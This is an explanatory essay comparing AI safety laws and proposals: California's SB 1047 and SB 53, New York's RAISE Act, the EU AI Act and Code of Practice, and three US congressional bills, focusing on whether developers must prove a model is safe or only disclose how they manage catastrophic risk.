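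## Laws that ask for proof and laws that ask for disclosure

In 2024 California's legislators drafted a bill that would have rewarded AI developers for certifying that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. They removed the reward before passing the bill, which the governor then vetoed. The state laws that followed require developers to describe how they handle catastrophic risk, but not to prove that a model is safe. European law requires more, and three proposals in the US Congress would let the government block a model's release.

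### The exemption in SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, on 7 February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, roughly ten times as many as any model had used at the time. The first version exempted developers from most of the bill's duties if they made a "positive safety determination". To make one, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one.

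The June text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), called this a "limited duty exemption" and made it slightly easier to get. The developer had to provide "reasonable assurance that a covered model does not have a hazardous capability", which the bill said did not mean full or practical certainty. The assurance had to include a margin for safety and allow for later changes to the model, including fine-tuning by outside experts trying to bring out the capability.

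The bill defined a hazardous capability as the ability to enable a catastrophe, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without such a model. The definition therefore depended on uplift, but the bill gave no figure for how much uplift was significant.

A developer could claim the exemption before training if the planned model would be no more capable than another model that was already exempt or plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. Otherwise, it could train and test the model, then file its methods and results with the state. Either way, it had to certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury. A developer without the exemption had to protect the model's parameters from sophisticated hackers, be able to shut the model down, write a detailed safety protocol and install safeguards before release.

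The penalty depended on the kind of error. If a developer claimed the exemption before training and made an honest mistake, it could avoid a penalty by reporting the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and switching the model off until the developer complied. If it overlooked a weakness in its tests that a comparable developer or a standards body had already identified, the exemption would not protect it. A court could then fine it up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, those fines would be at most $10 million and $30 million.

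The decision rule *D* > *K*/*q* + *mL* gives a rough idea of who would have sought the exemption. Suppose testing costs $1.9 million, the price of the wet-lab trial, and half of all models pass. If one pass in fifty is wrong and brings the $10 million fine, testing pays when the duties would cost more than 1.9/0.5 + 0.02 × 10, or $4 million. Securing a model against skilled hackers could easily cost more. A leading developer would probably have paid for much of this security anyway, so the exemption was worth more to companies further behind, whose models were also more likely to pass.

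### Why legislators removed it

CalChamber (2024), the business lobby that had brought the acrylamide case, called the bill's requirements "confusing and infeasible". It later argued that developers faced a catch-22, because they had to train a model to find out whether it was hazardous but could not train it until they had decided whether it was. This overstated the problem, since a developer could start training without the exemption if it accepted the duties, and could qualify for the exemption later by testing the model. But CalChamber was right that a certificate for a model that doesn't exist yet can only be a prediction.

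Supporters thought the exemption helped open-weight developers in particular. A page defending the bill, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said that a developer could publish any covered model after testing it and reasonably determining that it lacked highly hazardous capabilities. Open-weight developers can't keep safeguards on models that other people run, so they had the strongest reason to certify that their models lacked those capabilities.

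On 18 June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed amendments to remove the exemption. It agreed with CalChamber that assessing a model before training put developers in an impossible position. It also reasoned that exempting some models made little sense because the bill treated every model above the computing threshold as inherently risky.

The first reason justified removing only the route before training, since a developer could still have tested a finished model. The second is weaker, because the amount of computing used to train a model is a rough guide to its danger. The committee itself wrote that models trained with 10²⁶ operations "may end up being completely harmless", and it gave regulators a way to adjust the threshold from 2027. Until then, under the amended bill, legislators in effect declared on developers' behalf that every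 model it covered might be dangerous. Developers of those models had duties to meet, but they no longer gained much by showing that a large model was harmless.

The exemption would probably have become rare anyway. By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI could no longer rule out that their best models would help novices with biological weapons, so *q* would have been close to zero for them. Removing the exemption mattered more to developers of weaker models and to anyone who deliberately built a large model without dangerous knowledge.

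Developers would still have borne some burden of proof. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and from 2028 they would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor. The certificate would have confirmed the developer's compliance with the law, not that the model lacked dangerous capabilities. In August legislators softened the standard again, from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", and removed the penalty of perjury.

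Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, even though smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The exemption would have met part of that objection by excluding harmless large models, but the bill still would not have covered dangerous small ones.

### What the laws require now

California enacted a replacement, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which it then amended to resemble SB 53. The European Union's AI Act is older and broader. Developers of the most capable models can comply with it by following a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025.

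| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| What a developer must show | That it has published a safety framework and follows it | Much the same | That the model's systemic risks are acceptable |
| Who checks | The attorney general, with no compulsory audit | A new office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general | The Commission's AI Office, and usually outside evaluators |
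| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Duties if the developer declares a risk | Those in its own framework | Those in its own framework | Reduce the risk to an acceptable level, or restrict or withhold the model |

New York nearly kept a burden of proof. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

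SB 53 applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and describe any part that outside evaluators played. Without this requirement, a developer of open-weight models could leave out catastrophic risk. But the requirement doesn't cover a capable model trained efficiently enough to stay under the computing threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also points out that the state laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, counting only harm from a single incident.

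SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer makes them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A developer that honestly certifies a model and turns out to be wrong may therefore face no penalty. This spares developers the burden of proof that businesses bear under Proposition 65. But it weakens the incentive to test thoroughly, since the maximum penalty even for a dishonest statement is $1 million, about half the price of the wet-lab trial.

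### The price of a specific promise

The state can also fine a developer for breaking its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover but doesn't set a capability threshold or require particular safeguards, so a developer can reduce its risk of a fine by promising little or writing vaguely. The public learns more from specific promises, but those are easier to break.

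In an early dispute under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but acknowledged that the framework's wording had been ambiguous.

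Anthropic instead published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary. This separation probably lets Anthropic make more ambitious promises in the policy than it would if the state could fine it for breaking them.

The best evidence on how specific these documents are is a SaferAI study from December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Researchers scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Every developer scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and several judged their risks relative to competitors' models.

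The criteria build on a framework that SaferAI had proposed, so other assessors might be more generous. The scores also measure written commitments, so a developer that tests carefully but promises little would score badly. But written commitments are what California can enforce, so vagueness matters there even if the developer behaves well. Developers could also promise more than they do, since a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

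SaferAI also found that some developers had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish any material change to their frameworks, and a justification for it, within 30 days. Developers may redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but they must describe what they removed and why.

Outsiders can check less of what developers send to the state. Every three months, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and the public can't get these summaries through a records request. The office's first public report, which will cover anonymised safety incidents, isn't due until 2027. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were much more thorough, but they depended on access that SB 53 doesn't require companies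 to give.

### How the EU decides that a risk is acceptable

The AI Act comes closer than either state law to the exemption that SB 1047 lost. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm of the kind associated with the most capable models. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof, and the Commission decides. The developer's best argument is that its model is much less capable than the leading ones, so this option is useful to the same companies that would have gained most from the Californian exemption.

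A developer that can't make this argument has to manage the risk. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must find another way to show that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, while Meta refused. Under the Code, a developer takes four steps before it releases a model.

1. It identifies the model's systemic risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
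2. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It compares the results with measurable risk tiers that it has defined itself. It must leave a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements to the model and safeguards that might fail.
4. If it judges the risks acceptable, it can go ahead. If not, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, and then assess the risks again.

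Under the Code, a developer has to prove that the risk is acceptable, but not that the capability is absent. It can therefore admit that its model would help a novice with a weapon and still release the model behind good safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. Because of the safety margin, an inconclusive test should count against the developer, much as it would in an equivalence test.

The Code also makes blanket declarations harder, because a developer must define at least one tier that its model has not reached. A developer that places every model in the same high tier to avoid testing must still define a higher tier and show that each model is below it. OpenAI's work on the Critical threshold in biology is an example of what this involves.

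The weakness is that developers write the tiers and choose the margins. A generous tier would make almost any risk acceptable. SaferAI found that developers avoid stating how much risk they tolerate, which suggests that many tiers will be vague. But unlike California, the AI Office can demand further evidence, test a model itself and ask for its withdrawal. It can also fine a developer for supplying incorrect or misleading information, up to €300 million for a company with €10 billion in worldwide turnover.

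Developers send their safety reports to the AI Office and must publish a summary only if this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. A signatory could therefore examine a model's biological risks thoroughly and still not mention them at launch.

### Comparison with a model already shown to be safe

Full assessments are expensive, so the Code has a lighter procedure for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For a given risk, the developer doesn't need to hire outside evaluators, and it can submit a less detailed report. To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions:

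- The developer finds no materially different way in which the model could cause harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would increase the risk.

The developer must also know the reference model well, and that model must usually have been through the full assessment. These requirements are stricter than the comparisons with rivals' models that OpenAI made for gpt-oss and Reflection made for Beam.

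The procedure is also a sensible way to lower *K*. A developer that has assessed its flagship can release a smaller version without repeating the work and still make a true statement about it. The limit on scores should stop small increases from adding up quickly. The main danger is that the quick benchmarks don't measure the relevant capability.

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, examined how well popular benchmarks fit the Code. They used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists. Of the relevant questions, on average 61.6 per cent concerned a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2 per cent concerned its reliability. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

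The finding is weaker evidence about developers than it seems, because most of the questions came from a general knowledge test and a test of social bias, neither of which was designed to detect catastrophic risks. Developers test for those risks separately, with tools such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which was not among the six benchmarks studied. Prandi and colleagues conclude only that public benchmarks are insufficient on their own. Still, a developer that showed its new model was no better than an old one on these six would have provided almost no evidence about loss of control. The AI Office therefore has to check which benchmarks a developer used, as well as the scores.

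### The bills before Congress

Three proposals to regulate frontier AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. The original version, which she and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, required risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version still contains no binding federal safety standards. A developer would have to let outsiders examine its work but would not have to prove that its model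 met a fixed standard. If the tests were inconclusive, the developer could presumably sell the model unless the regulator found a reason to block it.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would most clearly bring back a burden of proof, because a developer would need a licence before releasing an advanced model. If a test were inconclusive, the model would stay off the market unless the regulator accepted other evidence. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

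The effect of a licensing law would depend largely on what applicants had to prove. OpenAI now says that its latest models meet its own High threshold in biology, so a regulator could not license them if it required proof that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. If the regulator instead accepted proof that the safeguards work, developers could apply with evidence they already collect, such as the results of searches for jailbreaks. A developer of an open-weight model would have much less of this evidence and might still need to show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities.

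The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Maloy said developers should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Developers and the government would share the burden. Developers' models would have to meet standards set by the government, but the government would do the testing, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

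The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. A European biscuit maker can lower its liability by printing "may contain nuts", but a warning wouldn't obviously help a developer here, because the victim may never have used the model or seen the warning. The liability would give developers a reason to prevent the harm, whatever they had declared. But it may not apply when a user deliberately builds a weapon with a model's help, because the model would be doing what the user asked.

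### Who would pay for the proof

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to make it easier to prove that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Evaluators who already know a model can start testing before the developer finishes it, which would reduce delay. They could also use classified knowledge of weapons, which company testers mostly lack.

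A government could also pay for large trials that cover several models at once, as METR has proposed. Suppose five developers each wanted to detect a rise in novices' success rate from 5 to 10 per cent. Five separate trials, each with two groups of 430 people, would need 4,300 people. A single trial with one group for each model and one shared group without AI would need 2,580, or 40 per cent fewer.

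The other two bills rely on independent verification organisations instead of government testers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this approach, praised the original FRONTIER Act in a statement published by Capitol Releases and called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers". Lizzeri's model partly supports this, because competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. But Lizzeri assumes that certifiers can commit to honest reports. If developers choose and pay their verifiers, the verifiers may compete by being lenient, unless the government punishes those who approve models that later prove dangerous.

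The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a different blueprint, argues that because there are only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. It also warns that a requirement to test before release is effective only to the extent that the government's testers can keep up. An overstretched agency would have to either delay releases or approve models it had barely examined. If it approved them, the public would learn very little from the developer's certificate.

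Some advocates want government standards regardless of who does the testing. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that transparency would keep falling short without binding standards and mandatory independent audits. California's record partly supports them, because a disclosure law can't make a vague promise precise. But there is still no agreed margin for biological uplift, which a binding standard would need.

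The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act will each expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless passed first, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it early in 2027, government evaluators might not begin routine testing until the second half of 2028.
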